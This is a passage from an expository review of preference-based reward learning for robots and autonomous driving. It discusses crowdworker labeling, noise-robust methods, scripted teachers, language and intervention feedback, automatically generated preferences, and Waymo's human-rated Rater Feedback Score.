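Asking three people to label each comparison and taking the majority reduces random errors. If each person is wrong 12% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 4% of the time, at three times the price. Majority voting works less well when all three overlook the same thing, for example because the camera is on the wrong side of the arm. In that case a better camera angle would help more than additional annotators.

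### Training and checking crowdworkers

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest of these datasets with human answers. The researchers paid about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. Each received a description of the task, standards for judging it and five examples that the researchers had answered and explained. During labeling, the researchers mixed in questions they had already answered and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also looked for common misunderstandings and rewrote the instructions to correct them.

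To test this procedure, the researchers labelled 300 segments of a simulated car turning left across traffic. Crowdworkers then judged samples of 100 with the description alone, with the five examples added, and with the examples and filtering. Each addition significantly improved the crowdworkers' agreement with the researchers, which reached 98% with both additions.

Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 98% of the time, while people comparing trajectories of a robot arm agreed with themselves only 79% of the time. The tasks differ, and a left turn that ends in a crash is easy to judge. The crowdworkers had also been told what to prefer, and filtering removed answers that didn't match. This approach is sensible when the developer already knows what good driving is and wants many judgements of it. If the aim is to find out how much room different people want a car to leave a cyclist,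 the same filter would remove the people who disagree with the researchers.

Ratings collected to evaluate driving, such as those behind Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, also require people to watch scenes and apply a common standard.

### Learning from partly false answers

Some wrong answers get through any filter, so the learner also has to tolerate them. Methods that discard every candidate reward function that contradicts an answer are especially vulnerable, because a single wrong answer permanently removes the right function.

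Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, avoid this by processing answers in batches. The developer sets the largest share of answers in a batch that might be false, say 20%. With ten answers per batch, the program keeps every reward function that agrees with at least eight. As long as no batch contains more than two false answers, the program always keeps the right reward function, without having to identify which answers were false. However, each batch rules out fewer reward functions, so learning will probably take more questions.

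They tested the method on simulated robots with a scripted teacher and reversed some of the teacher's answers. The table gives the final scores for teaching a two-legged robot to walk. Planning with the true reward scored 473. The standard method is the reward learning from PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm.

| False answers | Standard method | Batch method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 444 | 459 |
| 10% | 421 | 441 |
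| 20% | 402 | 447 |
| 30% | 277 | 417 |

On a simpler task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the standard method's result fell from 143 to 43 when the share of false answers rose from zero to 30%, while the batch method's result fell only from 138 to 111.

In these tests, the researchers set the tolerated share to the true share of false answers, which a developer wouldn't know. Overestimating this share seems fairly safe. When 20% of the answers were false, setting the tolerance to 30% made little difference, while setting it to zero hurt performance badly. But real mistakes aren't spread evenly over batches. If an annotator gets 10% of answers wrong at random, about a quarter of her batches of ten will contain two or more false answers, which breaks the guarantee for a tolerance of 10%.

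Xie and colleagues also describe other ways to handle false answers. Cheng and colleagues train a second network to detect and remove them, which requires additional training. Heo and colleagues blend pairs of answers into new training examples, which avoids the additional training, but a false answer can then affect the examples made from it. All of these methods are easier to justify for random mistakes than for a mistake that most annotators share, because a shared mistake looks like a preference.

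### Why published query counts can mislead

A paper may report that a robot learned a task from 1,000 queries when a program, called a scripted teacher, answered all of them. Researchers use scripted teachers because they are free and immediate, and because the reward function that produced the answers can also grade the trained policy. This makes it easy to compare algorithms. But using scripted teachers leaves out most of the costs described above, since a program doesn't need training, get bored or take longer to judge a longer clip.

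A scripted teacher can also account for things that aren't visible in a video. For example, the standard reward functions for simulated robots penalise large motor forces, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from their tasks because a person watching the robot couldn't see the forces.

Their results allow a rough comparison between human and scripted answers. On most of the Atari games, human answers were often about as useful as 40% fewer scripted ones, so 5,500 human answers were about as useful as 3,300 scripted ones. On the simulated robots, a human answer was at least half as useful as a scripted one. The researchers suggest that human error, disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace of their work could explain the difference. If a method needs 1,000 scripted answers, a developer might therefore plan for 1,000 to 2,000 human ones, but these estimates come from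 single runs on old and fairly simple tasks.

### Scripted teachers that make mistakes

A compromise is to program the teacher to be less than perfect. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six scripted teachers:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the segment with the higher return |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it makes more errors on close pairs |
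| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers at random |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if both segments have low returns |
| Tying | Calls it a tie if the returns are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

The short-sighted teacher represents someone who mostly remembers the end of a clip. In a long clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight.

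The researchers trained PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. Xie and colleagues summarize these results as showing that an error rate of 10% reduced PEBBLE's performance by 20%. Label smoothing, a common remedy that trains the reward model to be slightly less certain of every answer, didn't help.

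On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, the teachers that declared ties or skipped questions surprisingly led to better results than the perfect teacher, which always had to state a preference. This supports letting annotators mark ties and skip questions, although no person took part in the experiment.

Lee and colleagues gave each teacher only one flaw, to separate the effects. A real annotator may be tired, short-sighted and unsure of the task at once. She may also change her criteria halfway through, as one FARPLS participant did, but none of the six teachers does this.

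### What changed with people

*Uni-RLHF* tests the difference more directly by training on crowdworkers' answers and on scripted answers for the same tasks. The policies learned only from recorded trajectories. The table shows averages for one learning algorithm, IQL. In the first three rows, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The last row is the success rate.

| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Scripted answers | Crowd answers |
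|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (6 datasets) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand (9 datasets) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving (3 scenarios) | 70% | 63% | 71% |

On average, crowd answers were about as good as scripted ones for walking, slightly worse for mazes and the robot hand, and better for driving. This is encouraging because the scripted answers in the first three rows came from the same hand-written reward function used for grading, so people would have lost points for wanting something slightly different.

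Individual results can differ widely from the averages. In one walking dataset, a different learning algorithm scored 86 with scripted answers but only 26 with crowd answers. When the researchers replaced the simple reward network with a transformer, which can give more weight to important moments, the scores were 80 with scripted answers and 84 with crowd answers. The usefulness of the same crowd answers therefore depended heavily on the reward model. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the transformer is closer to how people judge a clip, which is by its key events.

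The strongest evidence for using human answers comes from driving. The hand-written reward had been adjusted over several rounds and combined eight factors, including 20 points for reaching the goal, a penalty of 40 for hitting another vehicle and small penalties for changing lanes and taking time. On left turns, cars trained on crowd answers succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for the hand-written reward and 52% for scripted answers. In one example, the car trained on the hand-written reward ran into a vehicle waiting at the junction, while the car trained on crowd answers stopped behind it. But the hand-written reward did better when the car was cruising (71% against 62%), and each figure comes from only three training runs.

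Yuan and colleagues argue that people consider the whole task when they judge a clip, while a scripted teacher adds up points within the clip. This fits the evidence from the delivery game that people consider where a clip leads. But the crowdworkers had also received detailed instructions and the researchers had filtered their answers, so other explanations are possible.

The paper reports that crowd answers consistently beat scripted ones on five Atari games, but in three of them the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The clearest difference was in Breakout, where the score was 34 with crowd answers and 3 with scripted ones.

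Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by uncertainty beat random selection when training the four-legged robot with a scripted teacher, and this finding did carry over to people. With only 100 crowd answers per method, Yuan and colleagues found that choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed raised the score from 47 to 64 on a maze task and from 43 to 63 on a hopping task. This way of choosing pairs also required several rounds of questions with training in between, so it saves money only if the annotators have something else to do while they wait.

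### When the task changes

Old comparisons can become incomplete or wrong. If the robot gets a new gripper, they may still reflect what people want but won't cover the new ways the robot can drop things. If the developer decides that quiet movement now matters more than speed, some of the old comparisons will favor the wrong clip, and someone has to watch the clips again.

Asking more than one question about each pair can reduce this repetition. Yuan and colleagues had annotators compare clips of a simulated two-legged robot on five attributes: speed, stride length, which leg it favoured, torso height and how human it looked. They trained one policy that takes the desired strength of each attribute as an input, so a user can request a faster or more upright walk without more annotation. In a small blind test, all five evaluators correctly picked the video meant to look most human, and four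 picked the one meant to look least human. Each pair takes longer to label, but the annotator judges all five attributes from the same clips. Users can't adjust attributes that the annotators weren't asked about.

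## Training with fewer human labels

Even with better questions and interfaces, a person still has to answer every question. Researchers further reduce the number of human answers needed by reusing each answer, asking for more information than just a choice, having a pretrained model answer most of the questions, or building comparisons from existing recordings. The methods that require the least human input also tend to capture less of what people want beyond completing the task.

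### Reusing experience and answers

The 2017 algorithm of Christiano and colleagues learns only from rollouts of the current policy, so it discards each rollout after an update. PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021, stores past states and actions and learns from them repeatedly with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm. Whenever a new human label changes the reward model, PEBBLE recalculates the stored rewards. For example, if a label lowers the reward for passing close to a cyclist, the reward also falls for every close pass already in memory.

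PEBBLE lets the robot explore before anyone labels its behavior, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The first clips then show varied movements instead of random twitching, which gives the annotator something to compare. In PEBBLE's benchmark experiments, a scripted teacher supplied the preference labels. People taught it only a few extra movements, which have no benchmark score.

SURF (Park and colleagues, 2022) has the reward model predict preferences for pairs that nobody has judged, then trains it on its most confident predictions, called *pseudo-labels*, as if an annotator had given them. It also trims clips at random, assuming that losing a few frames doesn't change which clip a person prefers. If a confident prediction is wrong, training on it reinforces the error, and trimming may remove the frames that show a near miss.

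SURF's benchmark answers also came from a scripted teacher, and results from later tests differ on how much the method helps. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports moderate gains for SURF over PEBBLE when answers are scarce. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that SURF scored lower than PEBBLE on average over six simulated tasks, reaching 43% of the score that SAC achieved with the true reward, compared with 53% for PEBBLE.

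Few-shot preference learning, by Hejna and Sadigh, reuses answers from other tasks. The method finds starting weights from which a reward model can fit any of the earlier tasks after a few training steps, then adapts those weights to the new task. Hejna and Sadigh report needing 20 times fewer answers on simulated manipulation tasks with a scripted teacher, and they also trained some policies on answers from people. The factor of 20 excludes the comparisons needed for the earlier tasks, which are easy to get if a known reward function can supply them. The new task also has to resemble the old ones.

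### Keeping a small dataset from misleading the robot

With only 100 answers, a reward model can fit every one of them and still be wrong about most other clips. Part of the trouble is the Bradley–Terry loss. If the annotator prefers clip 1, the loss keeps falling as the predicted difference in returns grows, so training never has a reason to stop. Bai and colleagues use label smoothing, with a target probability of 1 − ε for her answer instead of 1. The loss is then lowest at a finite difference:

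R₁ − R₂ = log((1 − ε) / ε)

This is 2.2 if ε is 0.1 and 4.6 if ε is 0.01. Smoothing didn't help against wrong answers in the B-Pref benchmark, but here the scripted teacher made no mistakes, and the problem was how few answers it gave. Larger values of ε worked better on tasks with few answers and smaller ones on tasks with thousands, which fits that explanation.

The policy can also go wrong by overestimating the value of actions it has never tried. STAR therefore trains a second, more conservative estimate of long-term value using only actions in memory, and discourages the policy from moving far from actions to which this estimate assigns high values. On a simulated running task, the policy's value estimates were 7% too high with STAR and 32% too high with SURF. On a window-opening task, the success rate was 65% with both the smoothing and the conservative estimate, 50% without the smoothing,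 41% without the conservative estimate and 10% without either.

Across six tasks with 100 to 4,000 scripted answers each, STAR averaged 94% of the score that SAC achieved with the true reward, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. The results with human answers are weaker. On existing human comparisons of recorded trajectories, the paper claims an average improvement of 29.7%, but STAR beat the best earlier method by only 5% on mazes and 3% on walking robots, and scored slightly below it on a set of robot-arm tasks.

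Bai and colleagues also taught simulated robots four new movements, using 50 human answers for each. One was a Hopper backflip, for which the 2017 researchers had used about 900 comparisons. The later flip needed far fewer answers, but it has no score or rating to compare with the earlier one.

### Asking for words instead of a choice

An annotator who prefers one way of passing a cyclist to another could also say whether she liked the extra room or the position in the lane. Basu and colleagues asked people about individual features as well as their overall preferences. This requires someone to design features that people understand. Holk and colleagues used people's explanations to identify which parts of a trajectory they liked or disliked.

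In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) have the annotator watch one trajectory instead of two and say how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

1. Before meeting any annotator, the program trains on pairs of trajectories with a sentence describing how they differ. It learns to turn each trajectory and each sentence into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that adding the embedding of "move faster" to that of a slow trajectory gives roughly the embedding of a faster one.
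2. The annotator watches a trajectory with embedding φ and gives a sentence with embedding ψ. The program records that she prefers φ + ψ to φ. No robot needs to have performed the improved trajectory.
3. She could have asked for any change and chose this one. The program therefore also records that she prefers φ + ψ to φ + ψ′, where ψ′ is the embedding of some other sentence.

For example, a linear reward might have a weight of 1 on room for the cyclist and 0.4 on speed, with each sentence raising one of these features by 1. If the annotator says "leave more room", the improvement over the original trajectory is worth 1, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the comparison in step 2 a probability of 0.73. That improvement is worth 0.6 more than the one from "go faster", which gives the second comparison a probability of 0.65. Training on the second comparison raises the weight on room and lowers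 the weight on speed, so one remark shows both what she likes and what matters more to her. In simulations, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone.

### What people made of it

The user study involved ten people and a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 questions by comparison and 20 in words. Half the group started with comparisons and half with words. After every five questions, they rated the trajectory that the learned reward currently ranked highest. The table shows how many found each method satisfactory in three respects.

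| | Language | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Answering in words took 11.3% less time per question than making comparisons, including typing time. Survey scores were 23.9% higher on average for language, and ratings of the chosen trajectories were significantly higher over the whole session (p < 0.05). But more people found comparisons convenient, presumably because pressing a button takes less thought than composing a sentence.

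The preparation took much more work than the questions. The researchers first recorded 321 trajectories of the same task and paired them with 496 sentences about three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and how well it picked up the spoon. The instructions to participants mentioned the same three features. The study is good evidence that language is efficient once a developer has anticipated what people will talk about, but the method would have worked less well for a participant who disliked the arm's jerkiness.

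In a follow-up, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (2025), Hirota, Yang and colleagues chose each trajectory by information gain instead of at random. Ten people gave this version 8% higher survey scores, but the difference in their ratings of the chosen trajectories wasn't statistically significant. There were only 32 trajectories for 20 questions, so random selection would have shown many of the same ones. Hirota and colleagues also point out that people often speak less precisely than the method requires. For example, "Be careful around that stove" doesn't specify which feature of the motion should change.

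### Interventions as comparisons

When a person takes over from a robot, she rejects the action it was about to take and chooses another, which provides a comparison without anyone asking for one. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the robot's proposed action and the person's replacement at every time step of an intervention. Training then moves the policy's action towards the replacement and away from the proposal.

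How strongly it pulls depends on a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that the program learns for each state. In states where a person intervened, its target is

gate = logistic( value of the person's action − value of the policy's current action )

Value here means the estimated long-term return. The target is 0.88 if the person's action has a value 2 higher than the policy's, and falls to 0.12 if the policy has since found an action with a value 2 higher than the person's. If the two values are equal, the target is 0.5, so a correction keeps some influence after the policy's action becomes as good as the person's. In states from ordinary running, the program has no human guidance, so it pushes the gate towards 0.

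The robot also earns a reward of 1 for completing the task, which a trained image classifier detects. In one task, a robot arm had to press a bell from above. A policy trained without the preference term tended to rush to the bell and slide sideways near it, which risks tipping the bell over. Mo and colleagues report high success rates, faster learning and less human intervention than earlier approaches on this and two other real-world tasks, pushing a ball and moving a bag of sand.

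A person provides all these comparisons, but she has to stand by the robot with a controller, and the method also needs a few successful demonstrations to start. The method's main assumption is that her action was better than the one the robot proposed at that moment. During a long intervention, each time step adds another comparison, even if the robot's proposed action would have been fine at most steps.

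### Asking a person only when two models disagree

Ghosh and colleagues propose ROVED, a method that labels most pairs with a *vision-language embedding model*, a small pretrained network that measures how well an image matches a sentence. Such a model is fast but inaccurate, so ROVED sends doubtful pairs to an *oracle*, a more reliable but more expensive source of labels.

1. The simulated robot takes 1,000 random steps, then 5,000 more in search of unfamiliar states. The oracle answers 250 questions to give both the embedding model and the reward model a start.
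2. Every 3,000 steps, the program draws 128 pairs of segments from memory. The embedding model scores every frame by its match with the task description, such as "open the door", and prefers the segment with the higher total.
3. The program compares this label with the reward model's prediction. If the reward model gives the label a probability of P, the disagreement is −log P.
4. When the disagreement is small, the program keeps the label. When it exceeds 6.9, meaning that P is below 0.001, the program reverses the label. The pairs in between are the doubtful ones, and up to 32 per round go to the oracle until the budget runs out.
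5. The reward model trains on all the labels. The embedding model trains on the oracle's answers and also learns to predict which action led from one image to the next, which helps it follow the robot's movements.

The threshold for a small disagreement is loose at first and becomes stricter during training. If the reward model gives the embedding model's label a probability of 0.9, the disagreement is 0.1 and the label stays. If the probability is only 0.1, the disagreement is 2.3, which would usually send the pair to the oracle. But if both models make the same mistake, such as failing to detect that the gripper scraped the door, they agree, so the pair never goes to the oracle and the wrong label enters the training data.

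On eight simulated tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with about half as many oracle answers in most cases and 80% fewer in the best case, opening a drawer. The embedding model alone mostly failed. After training on one task, the model also helped with a related one. In the best case, ROVED needed 2,500 answers for the second task, compared with 25,000 for PEBBLE. At the 3 to 5 seconds per answer measured in 2017, that would take a person about 2 to 3.5 hours instead of 21 to 35.

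However, humans may not have done any of that work. The paper defines the oracle as a human or a large vision-language model and doesn't state which was used in the main experiments. Those experiments used up to 30,000 answers and five runs per task, so the oracle was probably a scripted teacher, as in PEBBLE's benchmarks. In a smaller experiment, the oracle was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took about 5 seconds per question, compared with less than 0.009 seconds for the embedding model. ROVED halved the number of questions to Gemini without making the policies worse. It can therefore reduce the number of questions to a slow oracle that answers consistently, but nobody has shown the same savings with people, who make mistakes and change their minds.

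### Leaving the person out

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses pretrained models to answer every preference question. A language model receives each trajectory as columns of numbers, which helps it follow the order of events, and a vision-language model receives selected frames, which help it identify where things ended up. The program queries each model several times, randomly swapping the order of the two trajectories, and takes a majority vote. Its confidence in the result is the average of the models' stated confidence and the share of votes that agree. If four of five votes agree and the average stated confidence is 0.9, the program's confidence is 0.85.

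When the two models disagree, the program favours the vision-language model if the trajectories look very different, and the language model if their movement over time differs more. When both have low confidence, it leaves the pair undecided. Giving one model both the text and the images worked poorly.

PRIMT also uses the language model to create trajectories. Before training, the language model writes short programs that attempt the task, so early comparisons include something better than random movement. During training, it takes a preferred trajectory and spoils one important step, for example by closing the gripper late. The reward model learns to lower the reward at that step and keep it the same elsewhere. These pairs identify the step that determined the preference, which ordinary comparisons do not.

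On eight simulated tasks, PRIMT beat earlier methods that used pretrained models and came close to a scripted teacher that knew the true reward. It beat this teacher on two tasks, which must be due to the extra trajectories, since the teacher's labels are always correct under the benchmark's reward. Wang and colleagues also used that reward to measure the accuracy of the models' labels. Their results show that the models can recover a benchmark's reward without seeing it, but people who watched the same trajectories might have chosen differently.

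### Comparisons from existing recordings

Robot laboratories already have huge numbers of recordings, many of them failures. A developer who wants to train a reward model on them could label each frame with the robot's progress. This is easy for a successful demonstration, where progress can rise steadily from 0 to 1. If the robot carries a cup most of the way and drops it, the right number is unclear, but the run is plainly worse than one that succeeded. *Robometer* exploits this by turning recordings into comparisons of three types:

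- **Different outcomes.** Two videos show attempts at the same task. The successful one wins, or the one with the higher progress score if both have scores.
- **Different tasks.** The program takes videos of two tasks and picks the instruction from one of them. The matching video wins, and the other gets a progress of 0 throughout, however well the robot performed.
- **Rewound video.** As in ReWiND, the program plays part of a successful recording backwards. The forward version wins.

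The training data contain over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people. The network learns from the sum of three losses:

loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

The preference loss is the cross-entropy of the model's prediction of which video is preferred. The progress loss compares the model's progress estimate for each frame with a target. In a demonstration of eight frames, the target is 1/8 at the first frame, 4/8 at the fourth and 1 at the last. The success loss likewise compares the model's estimate of whether the task is complete at each frame with a target. Failed runs without progress scores contribute through the comparisons, so the developers don't have to invent a score for a run with a dropped cup.

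The test of how much the comparisons add used 976 new trajectories from three institutions, filmed in scenes that were not in the network's training data. The ranking score in the table is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training | Ranking of failed, mediocre and successful runs | Average score of successes minus failures | Correlation with elapsed time in successful runs |
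|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Preferences added | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Failed runs added as well | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The last column hardly changes. A network trained only on progress can track progress through a successful run almost perfectly and still give a failed run nearly the same final score. Training on comparisons corrects this even without failed runs, because rewound videos and mismatched instructions give the network examples of a lack of progress.

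The developers then used Robometer to improve an existing vision-language-action model on a real robot arm. The success rate rose from 20% (4 of 20 trials) to 85% (17 of 20) in at most 45 minutes of practice. With RoboReward, a competing reward model trained on progress scores, it rose only to 55% (11 of 20), partly because RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The improvement over the original policy is far too large to be chance. Robometer's lead over RoboReward is less certain, though on a second, two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70% while RoboReward left it at 20%.

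A person reset the scene between attempts, but nobody supplied new preference labels. To produce the data, people performed the demonstrations, wrote the instructions and recorded which attempts had failed.

### Tuning robot policies on generated preferences

Developers can also skip the separate reward model and tune a vision-language-action model directly on generated comparisons, using direct preference optimisation or a version of it for whole trajectories. GRAPE (2024) runs the policy several times and ranks the runs by whether they succeed and by penalties calculated for each stage of the task. A vision-language model helps to define the penalties, and a developer can add one for coming close to obstacles so that the ranking favours safer runs. NORA-1.5 (2025) ranks candidate actions instead. It favours actions that a network predicts will lead closer to the goal and actions that resemble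 a recorded demonstration.

Neither GRAPE nor NORA-1.5 needs a person to make comparisons, but both rely on assumptions about which behavior is better. With GRAPE, the developer decides which penalties matter and how much. NORA-1.5 favors actions that resemble the demonstrator's, which is reasonable for grasping a cup but would be less so for overtaking, because people may not want to be driven the way they drive.

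### Completing the task or doing it as people want

Most generated labels measure whether the robot completed the task. If two runs both end with the spoon in the gripper, Robometer's rule about different outcomes doesn't favor the one that kept away from a hot pan. Training on rewound videos can also teach a model the wrong preference. An arm that withdraws because someone reaches into its workspace looks much like an arm undoing its work, but most people would want it to withdraw.

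For many manipulation tasks, though, completion may be all that matters, and then comparisons of any kind look unnecessary. A success label needs one run instead of two, shows whether the result is acceptable, and can come from an image classifier. When the robot gets stuck, a correction shows it what to do, which a comparison can't. HIL-SERL, which Mo and colleagues used as a baseline, learns efficiently on real robots from such corrections and a reward for success. Robometer's own simulated tests also support the argument, since robots rewarded only for success eventually succeeded almost every time on the two tasks tested. The learned reward usefully cut the practice they needed by a factor of two to four, but they could learn both tasks without it.

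A reward for success alone did not stop the bell-pressing robot from sliding in sideways. Having the classifier count sideways presses as failures would fix this fault, but the developer would still have to foresee every other objectionable way of ringing a bell, which is the same problem that makes rewards hard to write by hand. Success labels also stop being informative once nearly every run succeeds, whereas people can still say which of two successes they prefer. Corrections are not clearly an alternative to comparisons either, since OHP-RL gets its comparisons from them.

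The argument for success labels is strong for tasks like inserting a peg or stacking blocks, where people would rarely disagree about two successful runs, but weak for an exoskeleton's gait or a car passing a cyclist, where nearly every attempt succeeds and people judge how it is done. A sensible compromise would be to train a reward model on generated labels first, then ask people to compare pairs of successful runs. There is some evidence that the first step works. After further training on 11,000 trajectories from another collection, Robometer's ranking score on that collection rose from 0.44 to 0.80, while the same pretrained network without Robometer's training reached only 0.10. But those trajectories were again successes and failures, so the result doesn't show whether a few hundred human choices between successful runs would be enough to teach the model how people prefer a task to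 be done.

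## Human judgement as a measure of driving and robot performance

After training a policy, developers must judge whether it is better than the last one. In a simulator with a known reward, they can compare returns. For a real car or robot, they usually measure how far its plan was from what a person did, check the plan against a list of rules, or count successes. These measures work badly when several ways of doing a task are acceptable but some are better than others. Researchers have therefore begun to build measures from human ratings and comparisons.

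### Distance from what the driver did

Most large tests of driving policies are *open-loop*. The policy receives recorded sensor data and plans the next few seconds, but no car carries out the plan, and all other road users move as they did in the recording. The simplest score is the *average displacement error*, the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions at the same moments.

Suppose the recorded driver started 4 metres behind a cyclist and followed at the cyclist's speed of 5 metres per second for five seconds. One plan pulls out and passes safely at 10 metres per second. After t seconds it is about 5t metres ahead of the recorded car, so its average error is 12.5 metres. Another plan stays in the lane at 6 metres per second and hits the cyclist after four seconds, but its average error is 2.5 metres, a fifth of the error for the safe pass. Likewise, if the recorded driver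 swerved left around a box, a plan that hits the box is closer to the recording than one that swerves right.

The main alternative is a set of rules. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from recorded drives, grades a four-second plan with the *Extended Predictive Driver Model Score* (EPDMS). It combines nine sub-scores between 0 and 1:

EPDMS = (product of four safety and legality scores) × (weighted average of the other five)

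The first four metrics cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and disobeying traffic lights, and a complete failure on any of them brings the total to 0. The other five cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. A car can score well whether it passes safely or waits safely.

If the rules matched good driving, trained human drivers would score close to 1. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drivers recorded in NAVSIM average 0.92 on its training scenes and 0.90 on its test scenes, losing points mainly on progress and lane keeping. The lane-keeping score is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. The wide pass from the earlier examples, which moved 1.5 metres off centre to give the cyclist room, would probably score 0.

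Scoring by rules also requires knowing where everything is. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, point out that a collision rate with a flock of birds is hard to calculate, and that a rule against leaving the road penalises a car that puts two wheels on the verge to avoid a crash.

### How Waymo collects ratings

Waymo created WOD-E2E, a public dataset, to address these problems. It contains 4,021 recorded segments, each about 20 seconds long, of events that are rare in ordinary driving, such as cyclists losing control, furniture on the road and people in uniform directing traffic around roadworks. In a trial of the selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving, an automatic search kept 0.1% of the distance, and people then rejected about 70% of that, leaving 0.03% of the total.

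Human ratings cover the 479 validation segments and the 1,505 test segments. Waymo keeps the test ratings private to score submissions. The rating process has three steps:

1. **Choosing the critical moment.** A labeller watches the whole recording, works out what the car ought to do, and picks the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the recorded car has begun to respond. This is often the start of braking or of a lane change. The labeller also writes down the reason for the choice.
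2. **Choosing the trajectories.** A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 different five-second trajectories from that moment. A program sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then keeps a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. A labeller selects three, at least one of which has to be good driving.
3. **Rating them.** Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a trajectory has several faults at once.

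Each of these ratings is for a single trajectory, but together they give a ranking of the three. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest rating for a safe and feasible trajectory, and the best trajectory in every scene is rated at least 6.

The fixed deductions don't quite fit that threshold. Taken literally, they leave 8 points for a trajectory whose only fault is unsafe driving and 2 for one with all five faults. Many third-placed trajectories score below 6, so raters must often have used their discretion. Song and colleagues had complained that, without a public scoring rubric, it was unclear what separates a 7 from an 8. The published deductions partly address that complaint, but the size of the discretionary deductions isn't stated.

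Raters also see more than the driver could, because their viewing tool shows each candidate trajectory alongside what other road users did next in the recording. This helps them notice a collision, but those road users were responding to the recorded car. If a candidate trajectory pulls out in front of a van, the van in the recording won't brake, even if its driver would have.

### The Rater Feedback Score

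A new policy will rarely plan exactly one of the three rated trajectories, so Waymo needs a rule for passing ratings on to similar plans. The Rater Feedback Score compares the plan with each rated trajectory at 3 and 5 seconds. If the trajectory has a rating of s, the plan earns

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the larger of two ratios:

- the error along the direction of travel divided by its tolerance
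- the sideways error divided by its tolerance

Within the tolerances, d is at most 1 and the plan earns the full rating. At twice the tolerance it earns a tenth of the rating. These are the tolerances when the rated trajectory starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more:

| | Ahead or behind | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| At 3 seconds | 4 m | 1 m |
| At 5 seconds | 7.2 m | 1.8 m |

At lower speeds they shrink steadily, reaching half these values at 1.4 metres per second and below. The program takes the highest score from the three rated trajectories, averages the results for 3 and 5 seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

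For example, suppose a plan is close to only one rated trajectory, which has a rating of 9 and starts at 11 metres per second or more. The plan has no sideways error, but at 3 seconds it is 5 metres ahead. The tolerance is 4 metres, so d is 5 / 4 = 1.25 and the score is 9 × 0.1^0.25 = 5.06. At 5 seconds the plan is 6 metres ahead, which is within the tolerance of 7.2 metres, so it scores 9. The average is 7.03. If the rated trajectory had started at walking pace, the same errors would have scored 0.28 and 1.94. Their average is below the minimum of 4, so the final score would have been 4.

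The sideways tolerance is wide for a car passing a cyclist. Suppose a rated trajectory leaves her 1.5 metres and earns a 10. At 40 km/h, a plan that passes 0.9 metres closer at 3 seconds is still within the tolerance, so it also earns a 10, although a rater would surely have deducted points for leaving her only 0.6 metres. The score also depends only on the plan's positions at 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan that touches her at 4 seconds loses no points if those two positions are right.

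### Whether the score measures good driving

Xu and colleagues checked the score on four versions of one driving model. To the first version they added training on the new dataset, then more cameras, then sampling several plans before answering, and they expected each addition to help in rare situations. The score rose with each addition, from 7.14 to 7.22, 7.30 and 7.39.

This is a useful sanity check, because a score that fell when the model gained more cameras would have been suspicious. But the steps are small on a scale from 4 to 10, and the paper gives no margins of error. The check also relies on the researchers' expectations about which model drives better. They did not ask people to compare the models' new plans, which would have tested the score more directly.

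Xu and colleagues also compared the Rater Feedback Score with the average displacement error for 19 entries to Waymo's public leaderboard. Entries that did well on one measure had only a mild tendency to do well on the other. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rater score than most, while HMVLM had a larger distance error than many entries but a rater score near the top. Xu and colleagues conclude that distance alone is not enough. Their evidence shows that the two measures often disagree, but not which is right. The reason to trust the rater score more is that several different manoeuvres can score well on it, whereas distance error is measured against only one.

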